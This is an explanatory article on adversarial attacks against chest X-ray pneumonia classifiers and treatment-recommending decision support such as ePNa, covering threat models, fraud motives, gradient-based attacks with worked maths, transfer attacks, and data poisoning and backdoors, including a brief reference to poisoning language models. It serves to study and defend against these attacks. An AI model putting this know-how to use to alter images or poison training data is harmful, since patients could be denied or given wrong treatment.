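# Adversarial attacks on medical diagnosis models that recommend treatment, and the harm they could do to patients

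## How an X-ray becomes a treatment recommendation

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the model give a wrong answer. If the input is a medical image, the model's finding about the patient will be wrong. Some health systems have begun to pass models' findings to software that recommends treatment, so an attack on the image could affect which drugs a patient receives or whether a doctor sends the patient home. How likely that is depends on the steps between the image and the decision.

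### From pixels to a decision

A digital X-ray is a grid of numbers. Each number gives the brightness of one point, or pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for models of this kind, has 50,176 pixels.

An image classifier is a program that takes this grid and returns one score for each category, or class, on a fixed list. Most classifiers for X-rays are neural networks, which do simple arithmetic in a long series of layers, each working on the results of the one before. Developers train the network on thousands of X-rays labeled with the right answers, rather than writing a definition of pneumonia into it. A training procedure gradually adjusts the numbers inside the network (its parameters) until the right class tends to get the highest score.

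Take a model with three classes: normal, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia, the same three that the developers of the privacy framework PriMIA used. The scores have no units and can be any size, so the model converts them into probabilities with a formula, the softmax function. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three scores, the probability of class i is

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃))

where e is about 2.718. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the three add up to 1. The table works this through for one imaginary patient, and then again after a modest shift in two of the scores.

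| Class | Score | Probability | Score after shift | Probability after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5 | 13% | 0.5 | 14% |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 2.0 | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Viral pneumonia | 1.2 | 27% | 1.7 | 47% |

The system needs a rule with a threshold to turn probabilities into a recommendation. For example, the rule could recommend antibiotics if the probability of bacterial pneumonia is above 50%. Otherwise, it could recommend supportive care without antibiotics if viral pneumonia has the highest probability, or looking for another cause of the symptoms if "normal" does. Under this rule, the patient in the table gets antibiotics before the shift but not after it, although their lungs are the same. The threshold turns a gradual change in the scores into a switch from one treatment to another.

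The percentages may also be inaccurate, even though they are calculated to add up to 100%. A model may give each patient in a group a 60% chance of bacterial pneumonia when only 40% of the group have it. Developers have to check for this separately.

Someone has to choose the threshold, and a lower one catches more patients with the disease (higher sensitivity) but raises more false alarms among those without it (lower specificity). To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model can have a high area under the curve and still miss many cases at the chosen threshold. *Clinical Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Pneumonia* tested a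 commercial algorithm on 387 X-rays from emergency patients with fever and respiratory illness. The area under the curve was 0.861, but at the threshold used, the algorithm detected only 58.3% of the pneumonias, while correctly clearing 94.4% of the X-rays from patients without pneumonia.

### Bacterial or viral

The distinction between bacterial and viral pneumonia matters because antibiotics act on bacteria, not viruses. If the three-class model labels a bacterial pneumonia as viral, the rule withholds antibiotics the patient needs. The opposite mistake exposes the patient to side effects for no benefit and encourages resistant bacteria.

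Practice is less simple than the rule, because specialists disagree about treatment even when they have a virus test result, and the three-class model has only the X-ray. The American Thoracic Society's guideline, *Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia* (2025), suggests no antibiotics for adult outpatients with pneumonia who test positive for a respiratory virus and have no other illnesses, though it rates the evidence for this as very low in quality. For hospital patients with a positive virus test, it recommends antibiotics because, as NEJM Clinician reports, doctors find it hard to recognise a bacterial infection on top of the viral one and delay may do harm. The Infectious Diseases Society of America refused to endorse the guideline because of its advice on antibiotics. Its *Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) Position Statement* (2025) accepts eight of the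 ten recommendations but objects to antibiotics for virus-positive outpatients with other illnesses and for virus-positive inpatients whose pneumonia is not severe.

A chest X-ray is a poor guide to the cause of pneumonia. *Predicting the causative pathogen among children with pneumonia* describes a statistical model that combines symptoms, history and test results. In one of its examples, an infant has X-ray-confirmed pneumonia, a moderately high temperature, a cough and a runny nose. The estimated probability of a typical bacterial cause stays low unless two blood measurements, C-reactive protein and the white cell count, are both moderately raised.

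X-rays are an imperfect guide even to whether a patient has pneumonia. In *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia*, a panel of experts retrospectively diagnosed 430 patients using all the evidence on each. Judged against the panel's diagnoses, radiologists looking at the X-rays were right in 71% to 76% of cases, a deep learning model in 71% to 73%, and emergency physicians in 63% to 64%. Radiologists with CT scans of the same patients were right in 79% of cases in one group and 90% in the other. An X-ray can also be taken too early to show pneumonia. Guyther (2026) summarises a study of 9,957 children with suspected pneumonia and a normal first X-ray. Of the 240 who had another X-ray within 14 days, 27 had pneumonia that was visible on it.

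A classifier makes a fair number of errors even when no one is attacking it, and an attack adds more. A clinician who receives a surprising answer from the model therefore has no strong reason to suspect tampering.

### A working system: ePNa

Intermountain Health, a non-profit hospital group based in Utah, has run a pneumonia decision-support system called ePNa, or ePneumonia, since 2011. The system's design differs from the three-class example in ways that matter to an attacker. *CDS in a Learning Health Care System* (Jones, Collingridge and colleagues, 2019) describes how the first version worked in four emergency departments.

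The software screened every emergency patient who had chest imaging. It estimated the probability of pneumonia from vital signs, the main complaint, laboratory values and the radiologist's report. If the estimate exceeded 40%, an alert appeared on the department's patient-tracking board. According to *Decision Support Tool Boosts Outcomes for ED Patients with Pneumonia* (2022), Intermountain set this threshold in consultation with emergency clinicians who did not want constant interruptions.

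If the physician agreed that pneumonia was likely, ePNa took more data from the patient's record, including age, other illnesses, earlier cultures, and whether the imaging showed fluid around the lungs or infection in several lobes. It used these to calculate the risk of death within 30 days, check criteria for admission and for severe disease, and look for risk factors for resistant bacteria. It then recommended diagnostic tests, antibiotics, and whether to treat the patient at home, on a ward or in intensive care.

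Imaging is thus one of dozens of inputs. A false finding from an X-ray would shift the estimate, but the patient's oxygen level or blood tests might offset that shift, which nothing could do in the three-class example.

*A Pragmatic, Stepped-Wedge, Cluster-controlled Clinical Trial of Real-Time Pneumonia Clinical Decision Support* (Dean, Vines and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the system helped in 16 community hospitals. In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital eventually gets the intervention, at staggered dates. The researchers grouped the hospitals into six clusters and introduced the system in one cluster every two months between December 2017 and November 2018. They compared the 18 months before each introduction with the period after it, leaving out the first two months of use while staff learned the tool. The comparison included 6,848 patients, 4,536 before and 2,312 after.

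Deaths within 30 days fell from 8.6% to 4.8% after deployment. Adjusted for severity of illness, the odds of death were 38% lower (odds ratio 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.79). The share of antibiotic prescriptions that followed ePNa's guidelines rose from 83.5% to 90.2%, the first dose came about eight minutes sooner, and the share of patients treated at home rose from 29.2% to 46.9%. Clinicians used the tool in 67% of eligible cases, but in only 36% at the ten smaller rural hospitals.

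These effects are large, but the study's design leaves some doubt about how much of them the software caused. The researchers did not randomise the order in which hospitals received it. The patients after deployment were also younger (a median of 63 years against 68) and had less chronic heart and kidney disease. Deaths fell by 3.8 percentage points, but a statistical model of the patients' characteristics predicted a fall of 1.4 points from the healthier mix alone. Unrecorded differences may explain some of the remaining 2.4 points. The study also included only patients diagnosed with pneumonia, and ePNa influences who gets that diagnosis, so the tool may itself have changed the mix of patients being compared. However, the odds ratio was almost the same (0.64) when the researchers looked only at the six months on either side of the change, which is evidence against a slow drift in care being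 the whole explanation.

Better antibiotic choice can hardly explain the result by itself. The net change in prescribing covered only 6.7% of patients, and it would have had to save more than one in three of them to produce a 2.4-point fall in mortality. Admission decisions, earlier treatment and the training that came with the software probably all contributed, along with any factors the adjustment missed. The trial is good evidence that a system like this is associated with changes in clinicians' practice, but weaker evidence of how many deaths it prevents.

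### Replacing the radiologist's report with a model

During the trial, a radiologist read the X-ray and wrote a report, and language-processing software extracted the findings for ePNa. Anyone who altered an image to influence ePNa would have had to mislead the radiologist first.

The arrangement was slow because it depended on a radiologist's reading, which took 20 minutes or more to arrive, compared with about 10 seconds for an image model, according to ReleaseWire's *AI System Accurately Detects Pneumonia in Chest X-Rays Within 10 Seconds* (2019), a press release on work by Intermountain and Stanford University. The two institutions then built a model that could send its findings directly to ePNa. In *CheXED*, Irvin, Pareek and colleagues (2021) developed and tested the model on 7,434 chest X-ray studies from 6,551 emergency patients and compared its output with the consensus reading of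 three radiologists. The area under the curve was 0.833 for pneumonia, 0.939 for fluid around the lungs and 0.847 for pneumonia in more than one lobe. For all three findings, the model agreed with the radiologists more closely than ePNa's report-reading software did.

An area of 0.833 means that, given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the model ranks them in the wrong order about one time in six. The model was still better than the existing step in the process, which is a reasonable argument for using it. But CheXED also removes the human reading that used to come before the software, and the comparison with radiologists included no altered images.

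CheXED does not distinguish bacterial from viral pneumonia. Its three findings help determine whether the patient has pneumonia and how severe it is, so a false finding would mainly affect whether ePNa raises an alert and where it recommends treating the patient. ePNa's choice of antibiotic depends heavily on the patient's record, whereas in the three-class example the decision about antibiotics depends directly on the image.

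CheXED's documented use is in urgent care clinics, which often have no radiologist at hand. By December 2022, Intermountain was running an updated version in five Utah clinics. CenterWatch's *Adaptation and Pilot Implementation of ePNa Clinical Decision Support* lists a trial that builds CheXED into ePNa for one of two randomly chosen groups of clinics. The trial was still listed as recruiting in August 2024. The public record is vaguer for emergency departments. Intermountain Health's *Intermountain Study Finds Computerized Clinical Decision Support Tool Helps to Reduce Mortality* (2025) describes artificial intelligence as built into ePneumonia but doesn't name an image model.

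ePNa itself is spreading. It runs in Intermountain's 22 emergency departments, and AHRQ's *Scaling and Dissemination of an Effective Clinical Decision Support Tool for Pneumonia*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a planned pilot in two more at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. A move like that needs fresh checks. Sheth, Carr and Dean (2025), in *Application of New Technologies in Pneumonia*, warn that such tools reflect the way one health system enters its data, and that a new system has to validate them again.

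### Who makes the decision

ePNa is an open-loop system: it gathers information and recommends, and a clinician decides. In a closed loop the software would act by itself, for example by placing the antibiotic order. The difference matters a great deal for an attack, because in an open loop a false recommendation still has to get past a person who can examine the patient.

Jones and colleagues measured how often physicians rejected the software's recommendations across 1,722 patient visits. Physicians rejected 16% of the recommendations on site of care, and in 84% of those rejections they chose a more intensive setting than the software recommended. They rejected 24% of the recommendations to send a patient home. They rejected only 7% of the antibiotic recommendations, most often because the software had missed an allergy. Clinicians evidently do overrule the software, especially when its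 recommendations seem not cautious enough. But these figures don't show how many wrong recommendations they would catch, since most of the recommendations in the study were presumably sound.

Overruling the software can also harm patients. *Decision Support Tool Boosts Outcomes for ED Patients with Pneumonia* describes a woman who had fallen off a horse. ePNa estimated her chance of pneumonia at 80% to 90%, but the staff blamed bruised lungs and sent her home with painkillers, and she came back worse. In the 16-hospital trial, too, patients whom doctors sent home against ePNa's advice died more often than those it had recommended for home care. Such experiences teach clinicians to trust the software, and designers are adding to the pressure to follow it. *User-Centered Redesign of a Clinical Decision Support System for Pneumonia*, published in February 2026, reports interviews with 19 emergency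 clinicians at Vanderbilt, who wanted the freedom to override recommendations but also alerts when they departed from the guidelines. The new screens mark whether each choice agrees with the software, which is sensible when the recommendation is right but nudges a doubtful clinician towards the wrong treatment when someone has tampered with the image.

Developers can also protect the model itself. Robustness techniques aim to keep its answer the same when someone makes small changes to the image. Uncertainty estimates show how far to trust each answer, so that the system can pass doubtful cases to a clinician. Privacy techniques limit what the model and its training process reveal about the patients whose X-rays were used to train it.

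## Who might attack, and what an adversarial attack is and is not

The protection a model needs depends on who might attack it. A check that catches a clinic inflating its bills may not stop a staff member who can edit patients' records. Security researchers therefore start with a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows, can change and must avoid.

### Describing the attacker

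The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists three broad goals: to stop a system from working, to make it give wrong answers, or to extract private information, for example by membership inference (finding out whether a model's training data included a particular person). An adversarial example, the altered input in an adversarial attack, serves the second goal. Some attackers will settle for any wrong answer, while those who need a particular one carry out a targeted attack. In the three-class example, an attacker who wanted to deprive a patient with bacterial pneumonia of antibiotics might aim for the answer "viral pneumonia".

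An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internal parameters and can calculate how a change to each pixel would move the scores. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. NIST calls the cases in between grey-box. Even with black-box access, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, according to NIST. The attacker can also build a substitute model, design the attack on that, and then try it on the real one.

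An adaptive attacker knows which defences are in place and designs the attack around them. NIST treats knowledge of the defences as part of white-box knowledge, but an attacker can know the defences without knowing the model's parameters, or the reverse. For example, a hospital might announce which published defence it uses while keeping its model's parameters secret.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) treats the attacker's choice of starting image as a basic part of any threat model. A clinic committing fraud can choose its patients' borderline X-rays, where a small alteration is enough to change the model's diagnosis. Someone who wants to harm one patient has to use that patient's X-ray, however clear the diagnosis is.

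The same paper questions the common assumption that the change has to be invisible. The attacker has to avoid visible traces if a radiologist will read the image or an insurer may audit it, but a crude change may be enough if software acts on the image before anyone looks at it.

### The payment argument

The best-known case for expecting attacks in medicine comes from a group at Harvard and MIT led by Samuel Finlayson. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, a preprint first posted in 2018, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues trained three classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease, melanoma and collapsed lung. The collapsed-lung model read chest X-rays and was right on 94.9% of unaltered images. White-box attacks that people could not see reduced its accuracy to 0%, and attacks designed on a separate model reduced it to 15.1%.

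They called the transferred attack black-box, but it was grey-box under NIST's definitions because the separate model had the same architecture as the target. Attackers with poorer information do worse. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites tests in which attackers had realistic, imperfect knowledge and at most 33% of attacks succeeded. But the preprint points out that developers build most medical image models from a small set of public networks, which makes the architecture easier to guess.

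The rest of the argument is about money. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate put medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Some providers already practise upcoding, billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Insurers respond with fraud-detection software and demands for proof. The preprint predicts that insurers will start to require a model to confirm certain diagnoses before they pay, and that whoever can influence the model will influence the payment. For instance, a positive chest X-ray often justifies a CT scan or a biopsy.

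*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) describes how insurance fraud might escalate. A fraudulent clinic would first submit images of other patients. Once the insurer began checking that each image belonged to the right person, the clinic would have a reason to alter genuine images instead. X-rays are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software can catch a swapped image by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones, but an adversarial change does not remove the features that identify the patient.

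Insurers and drug companies might also attack, as well as doctors. The preprint describes a hypothetical insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirms the disease, and that alters mildly positive images to avoid paying. In another hypothetical case, a drug company alters the scans in a clinical trial so that a model measures smaller tumours. The sums at stake are large. In one study, the median revenue of a cancer drug was $1.67 billion four years after approval.

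These attackers want a particular number or payment, and any harm to patients is a side effect. A fraudulent clinic will usually want the model to find disease, so the likely harm is an unnecessary procedure. Someone who wants to hurt a patient with pneumonia would instead want the model to miss the disease. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists targeted harm to patients among the possible motives of hospital insiders, along with sabotage of the institution, advantage over a rival health system, and hostility to a particular group of people.

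The argument is convincing about motive, because billing fraud is common and people who shape their records to satisfy one algorithm might well shape images to satisfy another. Its forecast that payment will come to depend on image models is weaker, and a fraudster gains nothing by fooling a model unless payment depends on it. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson answered "Nowhere close!" when asked whether adversarial attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in health care.

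### When gaming the system is a repair

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that the *Science* article looks at the problem from the insurer's side. Automated systems make mistakes, and the people who have to use them learn to adjust the input until the right answer comes out, which Slee calls a workaround. When a scoring system took over their decisions, welfare caseworkers in Ontario learned to enter clients' data so that the result matched what they thought each client needed.

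An adversarial example turns a model's right answer into a wrong one, and a workaround corrects a wrong answer. Researchers can tell the two apart in the laboratory because they know the right answer. In a clinic, nobody may know it, and then the two look the same. In an example from the *Science* article, a doctor is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller but expects the insurer's risk model to refuse it, so the doctor types in phrases chosen to get it approved. This counts as an attack only if the doctor is wrong about the patient.

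Finlayson and colleagues propose that the imaging device store a hash of each image, a short code calculated from the file, so that investigators could later detect any change. Slee's practical worry is that this safeguard would block workarounds as well as attacks, and would reduce doctors to supervised data-entry staff while leaving insurers free to deny valid claims.

The objection is strong for billing codes and written notes, where a doctor may have good reasons to describe a patient differently. It's much weaker for the pixels of an X-ray, because noise calculated to fool a classifier carries no information about the patient's lungs, and in an open-loop system a doctor who disagrees with the model can overrule it. Doctors can't overrule an insurer's model, so Slee has a point there. But the remedy is a quick way to appeal, which would also make the hash more useful, because an altered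 image is better evidence of fraud if honest doctors can contest a decision openly. Slee's complaint that the *Science* article neglects attacks by insurers is fair, although the earlier preprint had described one.

### Hard cases

Suppose a technician adjusts the contrast of a scan and an insurer's model then approves the claim. If the original was too dark and the adjustment is routine, the change probably corrected the model's answer, and this is ordinary practice. If the patient is healthy and the technician tried different settings until the model reported disease, the adjusted scan is an adversarial example, even if the change is visible and the technician did no mathematics.

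If the diagnosis is uncertain, the final image can't show which of these happened. A log of the discarded attempts would be better evidence, because someone trying to get a clear picture doesn't need to keep checking the model's answer. The *Science* article raises a similar problem with photographs of moles. Rotating an image can change a classifier's answer, and a dermatologist could in theory hold the camera at any angle.

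Sending in another patient's X-ray is fraud, but it isn't an adversarial attack in this sense, because the model's output may be correct for the image it receives. An identity check would help, but a more robust model would not.

### Poisoned, fabricated and faulty images

An adversarial example acts on a finished model, one input at a time. In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, planting bad examples in the training data so that the model learns the error. A common form is the backdoor, where the model behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Prompt injection also acts on a finished model, but through text planted in a language model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions.

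Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to compromise a health care model, with success rates typically of 60% or more. They also concluded that success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the dataset. In one of their scenarios, an insider makes a pneumonia detector miss the disease in certain groups of patients by adding 250 to 300 images to a training set of a million, which is 0.025% to 0.03% of the data.

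The attack scenarios are hypothetical, and the estimate that such an attack would typically go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months is expert judgement. For the type of network that reads X-rays, the evidence comes from laboratory tests, largely on everyday photographs, with some medical images. The claim about absolute numbers of poisoned samples draws on *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters but no imaging models.

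Raff and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, rating poisoning as unrealistic or impractical for a typical organisation. They cite evaluations in which it often failed, and note that digitally signing each image and its label would expose later tampering. Their ratings are also judgements, and a signature would not stop an insider from submitting a bad image. The 100-to-500 figure is a good reason not to rely on a dataset's size for safety, but nobody has measured it on a working hospital's pneumonia model.

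Fabricated images are different again, because there is no original X-ray. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* reports that image generators now produce fakes that radiologists often fail to recognise. The diagnosis model may describe such an image correctly, but the image doesn't belong to any patient.

Accidental faults, such as blur or poor exposure, can cause the same wrong answer as an attack, but nobody has chosen them for their effect. The *Science* article stresses that adversarial noise is extremely unlikely to arise by chance, so a developer who tests a model on blurred and grainy X-rays learns little about how it would perform under attack.

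### Are there simpler ways to do harm?

Anyone able to alter a hospital's images could probably do damage more easily in some other way. Raff and colleagues make this objection to Finlayson's cancer example, arguing that changing the diagnosis in the medical record takes much less effort than altering the scan undetected. In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), Stanford radiologist Matthew Lungren said much the same about fraud: "There are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system".

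Criminals can already get money from hospitals with ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) cites FBI figures of 460 ransomware attacks on US health care organisations in 2025. In the European Union, ransomware accounted for an estimated 71% of the security incidents that disrupted patient care in 2024.

The objection doesn't apply equally to everyone, as the table shows.

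| Attacker | Simpler method | When altering the image could still make sense |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals extorting a hospital | Ransomware | Hardly ever |
| Insider who wants to harm one patient | Changing the record or the drug order | The hospital monitors changes to records but not to images |
| Clinic defrauding an insurer | Upcoding, or sending another patient's image | The insurer's model must confirm the diagnosis, and the insurer checks whose image it is |
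| Company falsifying a trial | Swapping or inventing data | A model measures the outcome, and outsiders can inspect the images |
| Insurer avoiding payment | Denying the claim and waiting for an appeal | The rules require payment whenever the model finds disease |

The objection largely rules out the outsider who breaks into a hospital to cause chaos. It is weakest against people who supply images as part of their job but don't control the decision that follows. A clinic, for example, already has access to its own X-rays but can't edit the insurer's records.

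The insider who wants to harm one patient falls in between. Changing the patient's record is easier than altering the X-ray, but a false entry may contradict the X-ray, and the system may log who made it. If the insider alters the X-ray instead, the resulting error looks like one of the many the model already makes. This helps the insider only if they can reach the X-ray more safely than the record, and if no clinician notices that the recommendation doesn't fit the patient.

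The likelihood of attack also affects how much a hospital should give up for protection, since robust models tend to be less accurate on ordinary cases. Raff and colleagues offer a simple calculation. Let A be the standard model's accuracy, p the share of cases that an attacker has altered, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Assume that every attack on the standard model succeeds and that the robust model does no worse on attacked cases than on others. The two error rates are then

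standard model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p

robust model: 1 − A + z

and they are equal when z = pA. With 95% accuracy and 1% of cases under attack, the robust model breaks even at 94.05%. If the attacker alters only one case in 10,000, the acceptable loss is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. This treats all errors as equally costly and ignores the expense of training. An attacker who picks out the patients most in need of antibiotics would do more harm per error, which would justify a larger sacrifice.

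### The record so far

There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone maliciously using an adversarial example against a medical model in clinical use. The *Science* article reported in 2019 that nobody had found such an attack in health care. In 2026, Abtahi and colleagues still had to base their poisoning scenarios on laboratory results rather than incidents. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, told Healthcare in Europe that no published data exist even on successful ordinary cyberattacks against hospital radiology departments specifically.

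The lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence that none have happened than it would be for ransomware, whose victims receive a demand for payment. A successful attack looks like an ordinary error, and without a stored copy or hash of the original, investigators may have nothing to compare the image with. The record probably rules out frequent, crude attacks with obvious consequences, but not a few careful ones.

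Attacks in other fields give some idea of what to expect. NIST describes a case from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) involving a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than mathematical optimisation. The face-recognition service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of someone else.

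If attackers in medicine behave the same way, the technician who keeps adjusting the contrast is a more realistic threat than an expert calculating invisible noise. The expert's attacks are still useful for testing, because a model that withstands the strongest attack within a given limit will also withstand weaker ones within it. But a large change in contrast may fall well outside that limit, so developers need to test for it separately.

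## How changes too small to see can reverse a diagnosis

An attacker who calculates the noise, rather than trying out contrast settings, has to solve an optimisation problem to find the change that makes the model most wrong while staying too small to notice. Because the change is chosen this way, a model that is right about thousands of ordinary X-rays can give the opposite answer when each pixel changes by a single shade of grey.

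### The attack as an optimisation problem

Developers measure a classifier's error on each training image with a number called the loss, and adjust the parameters to reduce the loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right class. In the three-class example, the shift in scores lowered the probability of bacterial pneumonia from 60% to 39%. If the patient has bacterial pneumonia, this drop raises the loss from 0.51 to 0.95.

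The attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image to make the loss larger. Let x be the image, y the right class, L the loss and v the change to the image. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, give the standard form of the problem, which in this notation is

choose v to make L(x + v, y) as large as possible, with |v_i| ≤ η for every pixel i

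where v_i is the change to pixel i and η is the perturbation limit, the most that any one pixel may change. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 shades from black to white, so η = 1/255 lets each pixel move by one shade. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t and makes L(x + v, t) as small as possible within the same limit, which makes t as probable as it can be.

An attacker can use the gradient to choose a change without searching through all the possible ones, which nobody could do. Even if each pixel could only go up or down by one shade, an image of 50,176 pixels would allow 2 to the power 50,176 combinations. The gradient lists, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses the same kind of calculation for the parameters, so standard software can produce the whole list in one backward pass through the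 network.

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. It brightens each pixel by η where the gradient is positive and darkens it by η where the gradient is negative. It uses only the gradient's sign, not its size, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and changing one pixel less doesn't allow a larger change to another.

### A worked example

A linear model shows the effect without the complications of a neural network. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant b, to get one score for pneumonia:

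s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n

The probability of pneumonia is then 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), which is the softmax formula for two classes if s is the difference between their scores.

Suppose the image has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels and every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. The patient has pneumonia and the model gives a score of +2, a probability of 88%. With η = 1/255, the attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by one shade and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by one shade. Every pixel then lowers the score by 0.02/255, or about 0.00008. No single pixel matters, but together they lower the score by

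50,176 × 0.02 × 1/255 = 3.94

The new score is −1.94, and the probability of pneumonia is 13%. The attacker did not need the whole change, since altering 51% of the pixels would have brought the score to zero.

If each pixel moves up or down by one shade at random, most of the effects cancel out. The typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of pixels. That square root is 224 here, so the score moves by about 224 × 0.02/255 = 0.018, and the probability stays at 88%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. To move the score by 3.94, random noise would have to change each pixel by about 224 shades out of 255, which would obliterate the picture.

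The two images would look equally normal to a radiologist because their pixels have changed by the same amount, but only the attacker's changes all push the score in the same direction.

*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) tested chest X-ray networks on adversarial changes and on the same changes shuffled, with each pixel's change moved to a random position in the image. The networks' area under the curve averaged 0.75 on unaltered X-rays. The adversarial changes lowered it to between 0.55 and 0.57, while the shuffled changes left it at 0.75.

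### Why real networks take several steps

In a linear model, the gradient is the same for every image, so a single step is enough to find the best change. A neural network behaves like a linear model only for images very close to the original. As the attacker changes the image, the gradient changes too, and a pixel that at first needed darkening may later need brightening. A single large step uses only the initial gradient, so it may keep changing some pixels in a direction that no longer helps the attack.

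Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps. After each step, it recalculates the gradient for the altered image and reduces any pixel change larger than η to η. It also generates many of the attacked images used in adversarial training.

Projected gradient descent can be much more effective than a one-step attack. Ma and colleagues carried out white-box attacks on a network that detected collapsed lung in chest X-rays with 94.0% accuracy on unaltered images. When each pixel could change by at most 0.3/255, the one-step attack reduced accuracy to 16.3% and projected gradient descent reduced it to 0.6%. With a limit of 1/255, the one-step attack reduced accuracy to 1.9% and projected gradient descent reduced it to 0%. The smaller limit is mainly of theoretical interest, because changes of less than half a shade disappear when software rounds the image to 256 shades.

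The shift in the linear model depends on the size of the weights as well as the number of pixels. If the average weight were 0.002 instead of 0.02, the same attack would lower the probability of pneumonia from 88% to only 83%. In a real network, gradients take the place of the weights, and they vary between networks and between patients' images, so sensitivity to the attack varies too.

### Why an attack on one model can fool another

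An attacker who can't see the target model's parameters has to use a substitute model's gradient and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that the altered image also fools the target.

The linear example suggests why it can work. Suppose the weights of the attacker's substitute have the same sign as the target's on 80% of the pixels. The changes lower the target's score on those pixels and raise it on the other 20%, so 60% of the effect remains. The score falls by 2.36 instead of 3.94, and the probability of pneumonia drops to 41%. An attacker with a less similar substitute can compensate by raising η, but this risks making the changes visible.

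Networks trained for the same task tend to resemble one another. Bortsova and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the boundaries at which different networks switch from one answer to another are, on average, closer to each other than to the images. So a change that moves an image across one network's boundary will often move it across another's.

They tested how much the resemblance matters, using a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The attacker could not query the target and could change each pixel by at most 1% of the range from black to white, or about two and a half shades of grey. The table gives the target's average area under the curve for networks trained from scratch.

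| Attacker's substitute model | Target's area under the curve |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.75 |
| Same design, same training X-rays | 0.48 |
| Same design, different X-rays | 0.56 |
| Different design, same training X-rays | 0.64 |
| Different design, different X-rays | 0.65 |

The "different X-rays" came from other patients in the same collection. An outsider using another country's X-rays would probably do worse.

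Few developers train from scratch, however. Most start with a network already trained to classify everyday photographs from a public collection called ImageNet, then train it further on medical images. This made it much easier to transfer an attack from a substitute model to the target. When both had started from ImageNet, the target's area under the curve fell from 0.78 to 0.31 if they shared a design and to 0.50 if they didn't. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* used photographs and no medical training data to calculate a single pattern that could be added to any image. Such patterns fooled medical classifiers that had started from networks trained on photographs, including one for chest X-rays.

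A hospital that builds its model from public parts but keeps the parameters secret therefore gets less protection than it might expect. Bortsova and colleagues recommend less standard designs and more private data, but only alongside other defences. In their tests, transferred attacks barely affected networks trained from scratch on about 4,000 X-rays, lowering the area under the curve from 0.64 to 0.63. That result could easily mislead a developer, because these networks were too inaccurate to be of much use to patients even before the attack.

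These averages also overstate how useful transfer is for harming one patient, because an attacker with a single X-ray and no way to query the target model can't tell in advance whether the change will work. The attacks were untargeted, so the tests didn't measure how often an attacker could get "viral pneumonia" rather than some other wrong answer.

### What attacks have done to chest X-ray models

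In early attacks, Finlayson's group and Ma and colleagues each reduced a chest X-ray model's accuracy to 0%. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) argued in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* that such results came from narrow tests. They reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers and found that each used only one collection of chest X-rays. Nine tested models with only two possible answers, nine tested a single network design, and only five considered an attacker without full access to the model.

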